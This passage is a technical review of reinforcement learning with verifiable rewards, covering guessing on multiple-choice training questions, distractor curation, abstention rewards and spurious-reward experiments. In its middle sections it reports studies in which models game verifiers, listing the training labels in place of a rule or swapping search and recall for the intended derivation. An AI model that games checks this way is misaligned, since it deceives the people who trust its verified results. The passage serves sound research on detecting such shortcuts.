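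| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Llama, average | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test | Qwen2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 63.06 | 77.61 | 46.66 | 58.86 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 65.46 | 72.15 | 48.57 | 59.20 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 66.06 | 71.17 | 49.68 | 59.08 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 65.89 | 67.68 | 48.37 | 57.22 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 65.78 | 68.68 | 50.07 | 58.75 |

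One of Guo and colleagues' two conclusions is that accuracy falls when the number of options differs between training and testing. The table supports this well. On the two-option test, ten-option training scores below two-option training by 3.3 points for Llama and 8.9 points for Qwen2. Ten-option training has the lower guess rate, so the guess rate can't be all that matters.

Part of the mismatch effect is a bias toward certain letters. Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers of the ten-option test evenly over the letters A to J and counted which letters the models chose. Both models chose A and B too often after two-option training, but their choices were close to even after ten-option training.

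The paper's other conclusion, that people overestimate the effect of the number of options, is harder to reconcile with its figures. On the ten-option test, Llama scored 52.44% after two-option training and 58.61% after ten-option training. With 1,413 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 6.2-point gap is not noise. The claim fits the averages better. With four or more options in training, Llama's average over the five tests changes by only 0.6 points, and Qwen2's average is about the same after two-option training as after ten-option training.

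Results from the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct suggest that both the mismatch and the guess rate matter. Two-option training raised its score by 4.3 points on the two-option test but only 0.3 on the ten-option test. Ten-option training raised its score by 5.3 points on the ten-option test and 1.9 on the two-option test. Mismatch alone would not explain why learning transferred better from ten options to two than from two to ten, but a cleaner reward signal from ten-option questions, which are harder to guess, would explain it.

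Mixing the training versions is a reasonable default when the number of options in the test is unknown. Llama averaged 66.02% after training on equal shares of all five versions, practically the same as with the best single version. Qwen2 averaged 58.76% with the mixture, against 59.20% with the best single version.

Guo and colleagues also cut the training questions to two options, had models write eight new distractors for each question, and tested on ten-option questions. Llama's score rose from 52.44% to 56.12% when it trained on distractors it had written itself, about 60% of the way to its score with the original ten options. Qwen2 reached 50.71%, slightly above its score with the original options. Distractors from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B were hardly better, so the gain probably did not come from a stronger model's knowledge.

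### Weak and strong distractors

Adding wrong options at random also makes a question more likely to include a tempting one. If a ten-option question is reduced to the correct answer and one random distractor, the most tempting distractor has a one-in-nine chance of being kept, so the experiment on option count also varies distractor quality.

To study distractor quality separately, Guo and colleagues kept two options per question and chose the single distractor by its strength, the share of a model's wrong answers that select it. They estimated this from eight sampled answers per question. If three of the eight are right and four of the five wrong ones are option B, then B has a strength of 0.8. The weak version of a question kept the distractor with the lowest strength. The model never chose this distractor in these samples, since there were nine distractors and only eight answers.

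| Distractor in two-option training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| All nine kept (ten options) | 58.61% | 50.07% |

All of these scores are on the ten-option test. The gap between the weakest and strongest distractors is 3.9 points for Llama and 7.1 for Qwen2, and most of it comes from the weakest distractors scoring below random ones. Strong distractors beat random ones by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, which is within the noise. Distractor strength mattered more than going from two options to ten for Qwen2, but less for Llama.

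Guo and colleagues conclude that strong distractors make even two-option training effective. But they compare trained models with each other, so the result shows which distractors work better without showing how much two-option training improves an untrained model. Training on two-option questions with strong distractors also produces scores 5.4 and 3.1 points lower than training on the full ten-option questions.

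The training records show that with weak distractors, the share of questions that the model answered correctly in every rollout rose quickly, and its responses became shorter. With strong distractors or ten options, fewer questions became that easy and the responses stayed longer. Weak distractors thus reduce learning by raising the guess rate through elimination and by producing more groups in which every answer is correct. The shorter responses fit the pattern in Med-RLVR, where the model stopped working toward an answer that it could pick out at once.

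Guo and colleagues also report that distractors work best when they mislead the model being trained, but the evidence for this is slight. Llama scored 53.22% when trained with distractors that misled Llama and 52.25% with distractors that misled Qwen2. For Qwen2, the corresponding scores were 46.98% and 46.94%. Distractors chosen by the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 led to slightly lower scores than random ones for both models, so distractors that mislead one model may not mislead another.

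### Replacing the weak distractors

The method that Guo and colleagues build on these findings, Iterative Distractor Curation, rewrites the wrong options and leaves the question and the right answer alone. It works on one question at a time:

1. The model in training answers the question repeatedly, giving only a letter and no working. Distractors that it chooses at least once go into a pool.
2. If the pool is too small, a second model writes new distractors to fill the gaps. A check discards any that mean the same as the correct answer.
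3. The model in training answers the new version, and the new distractors that attract at least one wrong answer join the pool.
4. Once the pool is full, the second model writes one more candidate to replace the weakest distractor. The replacement stays only if it turns out to be stronger.
5. After seven rounds, the software looks back over all the versions and picks one with the most working distractors. Among those, it takes the version that the model answers correctly least often. Original distractors fill any slots still empty.

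Because the model answers without reasoning first, the procedure selects distractors that make its immediate choice wrong. In the formula, $s$ describes this immediate choice. The seven rounds took about an hour and a half for some 10,000 questions, while the training itself took 18 to 20 hours. Replacing all the distractors at once, without measuring their strength, gave lower accuracy.

Selecting for attractive distractors also selects for ones that are correct. In a sample of 5,000 questions, the check caught 652 candidates that meant the same as the right answer, such as thiamine for vitamin B1, affecting 4.4% of the questions. But the check rejects only exact equivalents, so a distractor that differs slightly in meaning and is still a defensible answer would pass, and the model would lose reward for choosing it.

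Guo and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about a heart murmur that the model at first always answered correctly. After two rounds of filling and two of replacement, the three supposedly new distractors are word for word the original three. Either the example contains a printing error, or the measured strength of the same options changed from one test to the next.

### Kept options against open-ended conversion

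Guo and colleagues then compared their method with the alternatives on medical questions. They trained on MedQA, with four options per question, and tested on five medical benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple-choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
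| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten by a model as open questions | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Options kept, weak distractors replaced | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper emphasizes gains over the untrained models, which are 3.23 points for Qwen2 and 3.27 for Llama. The gains are smaller when compared with training on the original questions (1.73 and 2.45 points) or with the best conversion (1.73 and 0.99).

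Conversion itself raised Llama's score by 1.0 to 1.5 points over the original questions but did not improve Qwen2's. These results roughly agree with the small difference Akter and colleagues found, and they give little support to the view that options ruin the training signal.

The benchmarks favor the methods that keep the options. Four of the five are multiple-choice, and Guo and colleagues had already shown that models do better when the test format matches the training format. On PubMedQA, the only benchmark without listed options, Llama scored 77.60% with replaced distractors and between 78.30% and 78.80% with the three conversions. Qwen2 still did best with replaced distractors, at 74.00% against 72.90% for the best conversion. But PubMedQA questions have answers like yes and no, so none of the five benchmarks has a large answer space.

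A check with three random seeds was meant to confirm the gains. Its scores for training on the original questions, 39.33% and 48.59%, match those of the untrained models, so that row is probably mislabeled. The scores for replaced distractors varied by only about 0.24 points between runs.

Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed from the same Llama model that Guo and colleagues used, which scored about 59% on MedQA in both studies. Guo and colleagues reached 62.14% with the original questions and 66.14% with replaced distractors, while Liu and colleagues reached 76.19% with unmodified questions. Liu and colleagues also trained on about 9,000 additional questions from the Indian exams, but the amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since they report gains of up to 15.5 points on MedQA from pilot runs with only 1,200 questions. Something else in the training or testing setup mattered more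 than the distractors, and better distractors might add less to a stronger setup.

Evidence beyond small models and medicine is limited. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest model trained, training with distractors it wrote itself raised the medical average from 53.91% to 55.14%. Its score on law questions rose from 68.32% to 71.05%, but that test has only about 100 questions, so the gain is about three questions.

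### Counting chance-correct answers

Guo and colleagues also measured how often the models got the right answer by chance. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to evaluate the reasoning in sampled responses from both small models, and people then checked the evaluations.

| Change to the questions | Chance-correct rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two options to ten (MMLU-Pro) | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| Original distractors to replaced ones (MedQA) | 0.260 | 0.110 |

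Both changes removed around 60% of the chance-correct answers. The reductions are too large to be sampling noise, given 400 annotated pairs of responses in the first comparison and 200 in the second. But they depend on the judge, because medical reasoning can be plausible and wrong, and a reviewer who starts from a model's verdict may miss the same errors the model missed.

The rate with ten options is also higher than expected from blind guessing. If every unsound response to a two-option question were a coin flip, a rate of 0.241 would mean that about 48% of responses were unsound. If the same share of responses were blind guesses among ten options, the rate would be 0.048, half of what Guo and colleagues measured. The difference is consistent with the models still eliminating some options without sound reasoning.

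These measurements weaken the claim that the number of options has little effect, because adding options removed as large a share of the chance-correct answers as improving the distractors did. However, cleaner rewards did not reliably make models more accurate. Training with ten options instead of two raised Llama's average over the five test formats from 63.06% to 65.78%, but Qwen2's barely changed, going from 58.86% to 58.75%.

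## Guesses without listed options, and how training guards against them

The answer to a question can still be easy to guess after the lettered options are removed. For example, the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5 must be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and it can't be 0 because 7 is not a multiple of 5. A random guess among the other four is right a quarter of the time, as often as on a four-option question.

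### Small answer spaces

"Is 1,001 prime?" has two possible answers. A request to label a review as positive, negative or neutral has three, and "positive" is a good guess if most of the training reviews are positive. The number of distinct real roots of a cubic equation can only be 1, 2 or 3.

A model can sometimes guess the answer from the form of a question. Suppose the problem is to find the largest possible value of $xy + yz + zx$ when $x + y + z = 3$. The three variables are interchangeable, so it is natural to try setting each of them to 1. This gives 3, which is correct, but the model hasn't shown that no other values give a larger result.

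In other cases the model can test its guesses. To find the positive integer with $n^3 + n = 1010$, it can try 8, 9 and 10 and stop when the equation holds. These rollouts nearly always succeed, so their success rate $b$ is about as high as the success rate $a$ of a derivation, and the gap $a-b$ that would favor the derivation is close to zero. This does no harm here, because $n^3 + n$ grows with $n$ and so no other positive integer satisfies the equation. Trial and error is a problem when several candidates would pass the model's check and the model stops at the first one.

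### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

A question can even contain everything a response needs to pass. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies such a case in rule induction, the task of finding a general rule behind labeled examples. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that captures the pattern, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the verifier checks only whether it gives the listed trains the right labels, without comparing it to a reference.

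A response can pass this check by copying the labels from the question, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound." GPT-5 Mini did this on one task. On another, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule, but it named individual cars, so a train counted as eastbound if it had any of those cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also create pressure to conceal such shortcuts, but the output alone is not enough to show this.

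To detect these answers, the researchers rename all the trains and cars, leave properties such as color and length unchanged, and check the same answer again. An answer that states a real rule still passes, while one that lists names fails because those names no longer appear. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. They gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 of them in the hardest tier.

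| Model | Trained with RLVR | Hard tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on hard tasks | Shortcuts on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | presumably | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
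| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | presumably not | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | presumably not | 1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 74% of the hard tasks. Helff and colleagues found no cases of it in the models they class as trained without RLVR, and they conclude that the behavior is specific to RLVR-trained models.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Among the open models with known training, Olmo-3 took no shortcuts at either size tested, while Olmo-3.1, which had more RLVR in the same setup, took 13. The amount of reasoning also matters, since GPT-5 Mini took no shortcuts at low effort and more than 80 at high effort. Only about half of the Ministral models' outputs had valid syntax, so they had fewer chances to pass, with or without a shortcut.

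Helff and colleagues got better evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the label check and the other by the renamed check. With the label check as the reward, the model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the label score kept rising while the renamed score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is one pair of runs on one kind of task, but the runs differed only in the verifier.

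The algebra for guesses predicts this result. A list of labels always passes, so its success rate $b$ is 1, and the update favors listing over any attempt at induction that sometimes fails. The late onset also makes sense, because GRPO can't reinforce a list until some rollout contains one.

### Shortcuts in scientific problems

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for similar behavior in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They use the term "solution hacking" for cases where a model replaces the step a problem is meant to test with search, guessing or recall. In one physics example, the model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, recalled that the shape is a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

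Ren and colleagues had a panel of three AI models judge the solutions. Of all solutions, right or wrong, the panel flagged 2.2% for textbook problems, 28.3% for contest problems and 37.4% for problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. Among answers that counted as correct, the panel flagged the largest share for GPT-4.1 (44.1%) and the smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (8.2%). Part of the rise with difficulty comes from the choice of models, because the weaker ones were not tested on the textbook problems. With only the strongest version of each model family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

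Literal search accounted for a minority of these cases. In mathematics, numerical search, enumeration and extrapolation from a few cases made up about a quarter of the flagged solutions. In physics, the most common shortcut was to assert a formula, and in chemistry it was to guess a substance and check it against the data. The form of the answer also seemed to matter. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, but 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, though they don't claim to have shown this.

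The panel agreed with human experts on 75.4% of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms, but they deliberately chose a sample rich in shortcuts. At the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions truly contain shortcuts. However, a separate correction based on an earlier version of the judge raised the estimates in all three subjects.

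The definition is also debatable in some cases. One problem asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product, tested the odd numbers near 200,162 and found six primes with that product. This search skipped the intended number theory, and Ren and colleagues count it as a hack. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so multiplying the six primes together proves the answer.

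They also tried instructions that forbid shortcuts and let the model say it can't solve the problem rigorously. Under the strictest version, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were correct and used no shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

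Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR causes these shortcuts because a reward for the final answer makes guessing and checking better than giving up. Their audit doesn't show this, and they name a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. Some of their results don't fit a simple version of the idea. Shortcuts became rarer in successive GPT and Gemini versions, and GPT-4.1, which they included as a deliberately weak reference, had the highest rate. Weak models take shortcuts because they get stuck more often, whatever their training.

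### Removing questions that a model can guess

*Kimi k1.5* describes a way to find guessable questions. The developers tell a model to guess the answer without reasoning steps, and they drop the question if any of eight guesses is correct. They report that eight attempts remove most easily guessed questions. If each guess independently succeeds with probability $b$, the rule removes a question with probability $1-(1-b)^8$.

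| Guess rate | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99.6% |
| 1/4 | 90.0% |
| 1/10 | 57.0% |
| 1/100 | 7.7% |
| 1/1000 | 0.8% |

Suppose a pool of 10,000 questions contains 2,000 with a guess rate of 1/4 and 8,000 with a guess rate of 1/1000, the rate for a uniform guess at an AIME answer. The screen removes about 1,800 of the guessable questions and only 64 of the others, which lowers the guessable share from 20% to about 2.5%.

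Real losses could be larger. A correct answer without written reasoning may reflect knowledge rather than luck, and the screen removes the question in either case. *Kimi k1.5* doesn't report what share of questions it removed. The screen is also more likely to keep questions with wrong reference answers, since a model seldom guesses those answers. And because it forbids reasoning, it doesn't detect answers that a model can find by trial. For example, a model is unlikely to guess the six primes in eight attempts, but it can find them by a short search.

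The more common filter drops questions that a model always answers correctly. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, removed questions that a Qwen model got right in all eight attempts. This filter would keep 99.6% of yes/no questions on which the model guesses blindly, whereas the Kimi rule would remove 99.6% of them.

### Rewriting the questions

Rewriting can save questions that screening would remove. In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained a finance model at the Chinese company Baidu, and much of their material was multiple-choice exam questions. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn these into open-ended questions, each built around one of the original choices, so one exam question could produce several new ones. Because rewriting can introduce errors, they kept only the questions that were clear, complete, solvable and easy to check, about 32,000 in total. They don't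 say how many they discarded, and they didn't train on the original questions for comparison. In the comparisons by Akter and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, conversion had small effects on accuracy.

A question without lettered options can still have few possible answers. For example, "Does a rise in interest rates raise or lower the price of existing bonds?" has only two.

Du and colleagues at Tencent converted multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions into short-answer questions. "Prove that there are exactly 12 solutions" might become "How many solutions are there?", in which case the reward no longer depends on the proof. Free-form answers are harder to check, so the researchers trained a separate model to verify them and deleted questions with long answers, such as matrices.

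*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a widely used set of 17,000 mathematics problems whose answers are all integers. This format was meant to make answers easy for a program to read, not to prevent guessing. When the original answer was an expression, a language model rewrote the question to ask for an integer computed from it.

The worked example in *DAPO* shows what this can do to a question. The original problem asks for the smallest possible $x$ if

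$$x^2 + y^2 - 22x - 16y + 113 = 0,$$

and it lists the answer as $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The new version tells the model that the answer is an integer minus a multiple of a square root, and asks for the sum of the three integers involved, $11 + 2 + 6 = 19$. But the listed answer is wrong. The equation describes a circle with center $(11, 8)$ and radius $\sqrt{72} = 6\sqrt{2}$, so the smallest $x$ is $11 - 6\sqrt{2}$. The integers in the correct answer are 11, 6 and 2, which also add up to 19.

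The conversion happened to repair a bad reference answer, but it would also reward a model that made the same mistake. Adding up the parts of an answer can't make a guess less likely to succeed, because the right expression still gives the right sum and some wrong expressions now do too. For example, the probabilities 1/6, 2/5 and 3/4 all become 7 if the question asks for numerator plus denominator. The rewritten question also reveals the form of the answer, and it can cause correct work to be rejected. It doesn't ask for the simplest form, so a model could correctly write $6\sqrt{2}$ as $3\sqrt{8}$ and get a sum of 22.

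Developers can avoid such rewriting by keeping only problems whose answers are already integers, but this discards much of the data. *ReDiPPO* (2026) filtered DeepMath-103K this way and kept 40,188 of its roughly 103,000 problems.

### The correction for guessing

Examiners have long dealt with guessing through scoring. On a test with $n$ options per question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $1/(n-1)$ points, and a blank earns 0. A blind guess then gains nothing on average:

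$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot 1 - \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1} = 0.$$

It would be easy to use this score as the reward in RLVR. With GRPO, however, it changes nothing if every response is either right or wrong. The correction turns a reward $r$ of 1 or 0 into

$$r' = \frac{n}{n-1}\,r - \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Subtracting the group's mean cancels the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $n/(n-1)$, so every advantage is the same as before. For example, if the group with three right answers out of eight is now on a four-option question, the rewards are 1 and −1/3. Their mean is 1/6 and their standard deviation is 0.645, so the advantages are again +1.29 and −0.77.

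*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for the normalized advantages. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one, so the formula doesn't include the reward values. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about any two-valued reward. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested this by shifting and rescaling the rewards of fixed groups of responses, and found no systematic change in the training coefficients. For the same reason, Du and colleagues' use of rewards of 1 and 0 instead of DAPO's 1 and −1 makes the average reward easier to read but doesn't affect the normalized advantages.

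The correction does have an effect in variants of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation, where it multiplies every advantage by $n/(n-1)$, which is 2 for two options and 4/3 for four. The average difference between perfect reasoning and blind guessing is then 1 for any number of options. But the noise grows by the same factor, so lucky guesses interfere with learning as much as before.

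### Rewarding "I don't know"

Penalizing wrong answers corrects for guessing on exams because students can leave a question blank. A model also needs the option to decline. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $d$ and declining earns 0, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds $d/(1+d)$. With the examiners' penalty of $1/(n-1)$ for a question with $n$ options, this threshold is $1/n$, so a model with even slight knowledge should still answer. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%.

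Suppose that two of eight rollouts on a four-option question are right, four are wrong and two decline to answer. The advantages now depend on the penalty:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1/3 | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, GRPO discourages declining to answer as strongly as answering wrongly. Consistent with this, *TruthRL* (2025) found that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while penalizing wrong answers preserved some of it.

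Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for declining to answer in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two small models on medical questions with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1, and declining between −0.5 and 0.3. The table also shows how likely an answer must be to be right before answering has a higher expected reward than declining.

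| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

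Setting the reward for declining to −0.5 is equivalent to using the examiners' correction. Adding 0.5 to the three rewards and dividing by 1.5 gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1/3 for a wrong answer, and such changes don't affect GRPO. Both models stopped declining altogether under this setting, where the penalty only makes blind guesses break even and so gives a model no reason to decline.

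Higher rewards did produce abstention. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 17 percentage points compared with the untrained model, but its right answers fell by about as much. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 71% to 82%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Granite's refusal to answer anything at 0.3 matches a theory by Che, Yuan and colleagues in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). They show that a model can drift toward declining every question if answering them all would lose points on average, even when it could still gain points by answering some of them. The model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training it to decline hard ones also makes it more likely to decline easier ones. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't prevent this,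 because its gradient shrinks along with the reward's. When Granite had to answer every question, it got 46.8% right, below the 50% and 65% thresholds at which it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, above all four thresholds, and kept answering. *KARL* (2026) describes the last stage of such a collapse, when every rollout in a group declines and learning stops.

GRPO's normalization can also cancel the effect of the chosen penalty. If seven of eight rollouts decline and one answers, the lone answer gets an advantage of +2.65 when right and −2.65 when wrong, whether the penalty is 1/3 or 4. Che and colleagues note that training then behaves as though the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%.

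Abstention rewards face the opposite problem on open-ended questions, where models may never decline to answer. On competition mathematics, the untrained Granite model said "I don't know" in 0.03% of its responses, and it never did after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues got it to decline by first fine-tuning it on data in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the answers. After further training with an abstention reward of −0.5, it answered 35% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 39%. Without that training, it was right on 46% and wrong on 54%.

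Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer during training and state how confident it is. The reward depends on both whether the answer is correct and how accurate the stated confidence is. Developers can then withhold low-confidence answers when they deploy the model. In Che and colleagues' language-model experiments, the method raised accuracy and made the stated confidence more reliable, and the model answered more questions than under the penalty rule.

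## Experiments with random, format-only and wrong rewards

With a ground-truth reward, lucky guesses weaken the training signal, but it still favors correct answers overall. Shao and colleagues tested what happens without that signal by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five reward rules, ranging from the ordinary check against the correct answer to a coin flip, and comparing the gains.

Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by more than 20 points with either a random reward or a reward for matching a wrong answer. The theory of verifier errors by Rad and colleagues predicts neither gain. Under that theory, accuracy should only drift with a random reward, which accepts good and bad responses equally often. It should fall when the reward is for matching a wrong answer, because some incorrect responses are accepted and no correct ones are.

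### Five rewards

The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of math problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each question in a batch of 64, and GRPO used the resulting 1,024 rollouts in eight successive updates. The main runs lasted 300 steps, which took about a day on eight GPUs. Shao and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

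The ground-truth reward is the usual rule, which checks the model's answer against the stored answer. The majority-vote reward replaces the stored answer with the model's own most common answer. The model answers each question 64 times before training, and its most common answer becomes the label and stays fixed, even if it is wrong.

The model's standard prompt asks for the final answer in a box, and the format reward gives a rollout 1 if it contains a non-empty box. A model that put 7 in the box for every question would earn the full reward. The random reward gives each rollout a 1 with a fixed probability $\gamma$, which was 0.5 in the main runs.

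For the incorrect-label reward, Shao and colleagues took the majority-vote labels and kept only the questions where the label was wrong. A rollout earned 1 for matching the wrong label and 0 for any other answer, including the correct one. These labels were mistakes that the model made often. If they had been arbitrary wrong numbers, the model would have learned nothing, because no rollout would have matched them and all the rewards in each group would have been the same. This run also used different questions from the other four, and probably harder ones, since the model's most common answer to each was wrong.

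### Results on MATH-500

The untrained model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt. The table gives its accuracy halfway through training and at the end.

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
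| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

With 500 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the smallest of these gains is too large to be noise. The 2-point gap between ground truth and majority vote could be noise. The incorrect-label run used only the majority-vote labels that were wrong, yet its gain was only about 3 points smaller than that of the full majority-vote run. Shao and colleagues also tried a published method that trains on a single question with its correct answer, and it gained 26.0 points.

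Accuracy had leveled off by step 150 under the three rewards that compare answers with a label. It was still rising under the random reward, while under the format reward it later fell by 8 points. The decline may have occurred because a format reward places no further constraint on the answer once nearly every rollout contains a box.

The order of the random and format rewards therefore depends on when training stops. An earlier draft had the opposite order, with a gain of 19.8 points for format rewards and 15.8 for random rewards. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, gives those figures in the Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The revised 2026 version, which Shao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the table's figures for random and ground-truth rewards.

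The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with all five rewards. Most helped within 50 steps, but the random reward took more than 100 steps and added only 4.9 points on AMC. For the 7B model, the AMC gains in the paper's text match the MATH-500 gains to the decimal, which is probably a copying error, but the paper's graphs do show large AMC gains.

### Results on newer questions

On AIME 2024, the ground-truth reward raised the 7B model's accuracy by 15.3 points. Format rewards added 10.3 points, while incorrect-label and random rewards each added 10.2. Each of these smaller gains amounts to about three more problems solved, or about two-thirds of the gain from the ground-truth reward.

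The results were very different on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models in the study. The ground-truth reward had a clear advantage there, and the changes with the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5, which is between one and two problems. Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about 2 points on AIME may mean nothing, so some of these rewards may have had no effect.

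They suggest that spurious rewards mostly bring out knowledge the model already has, and that the 2025 problems are further from that knowledge. Contamination of the older benchmarks is another possible explanation. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, accuracy improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random or incorrect ones. On either explanation, spurious rewards work nearly as well as correct ones only on the older benchmarks.

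### Why random rewards should not help

When rewards are random, most of the rewarded rollouts on an easy question are correct, but this doesn't explain the gain. Most of the unrewarded rollouts are correct too, and GRPO makes those less likely.

Suppose that 12 of the 16 rollouts for a question are correct and a coin flip decides each reward. On average, six correct rollouts and two wrong ones earn 1, and the same numbers earn 0. Half the group then has a reward of 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The six positive advantages on correct rollouts cancel the six negative ones, and the advantages on wrong rollouts cancel in the same way.

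Random rewards may favor the correct rollouts in any one group, but they are equally likely to favor the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues prove that when the rewards are fair coin flips, each rollout's advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero. In their slides, Shao and colleagues apply the same argument to writing habits. If most responses share a habit, random rewards will often favor it, but they will penalize it equally often.

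The average push from the reward is therefore zero, so the explanation must lie elsewhere. Shao and colleagues propose clipping, which they argue favors responses the model was already likely to give, but Chen and colleagues calculate that this bias is too small to act as a learning signal.

### Changing the probability of a random reward

Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward run with $\gamma$ set to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. With each of the four nonzero values, accuracy on MATH-500 fluctuated for a while, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed there. These four runs differed mainly in how long this took.

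With $\gamma = 0$, the model did not change, because every rollout earned 0 and a group with identical rewards gives no update. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would have the same effect. The Interconnects article concludes that if a verifier is so strict that the model almost never passes, training comes close to the case of $\gamma = 0$.

GRPO's normalization helps explain why the other values gave similar results. It divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages in every mixed group have the same overall spread whatever $\gamma$ is. However, $\gamma$ does change how many groups are mixed and how the advantages are distributed among the rollouts.

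| Reward probability | Groups of 16 with mixed rewards | Mixed groups per batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 64 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 99.7% | 64 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

At a reward probability of 0.001, typically only one question in a batch has any effect. One of its rollouts, chosen at random, gets an advantage of +3.87, and the other fifteen get −0.26. This was still enough to raise accuracy by at least 15 points, perhaps partly because the usual optimizers for language models rescale small gradients, so a weak signal can still change the parameters substantially.

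### Why wrong labels might help

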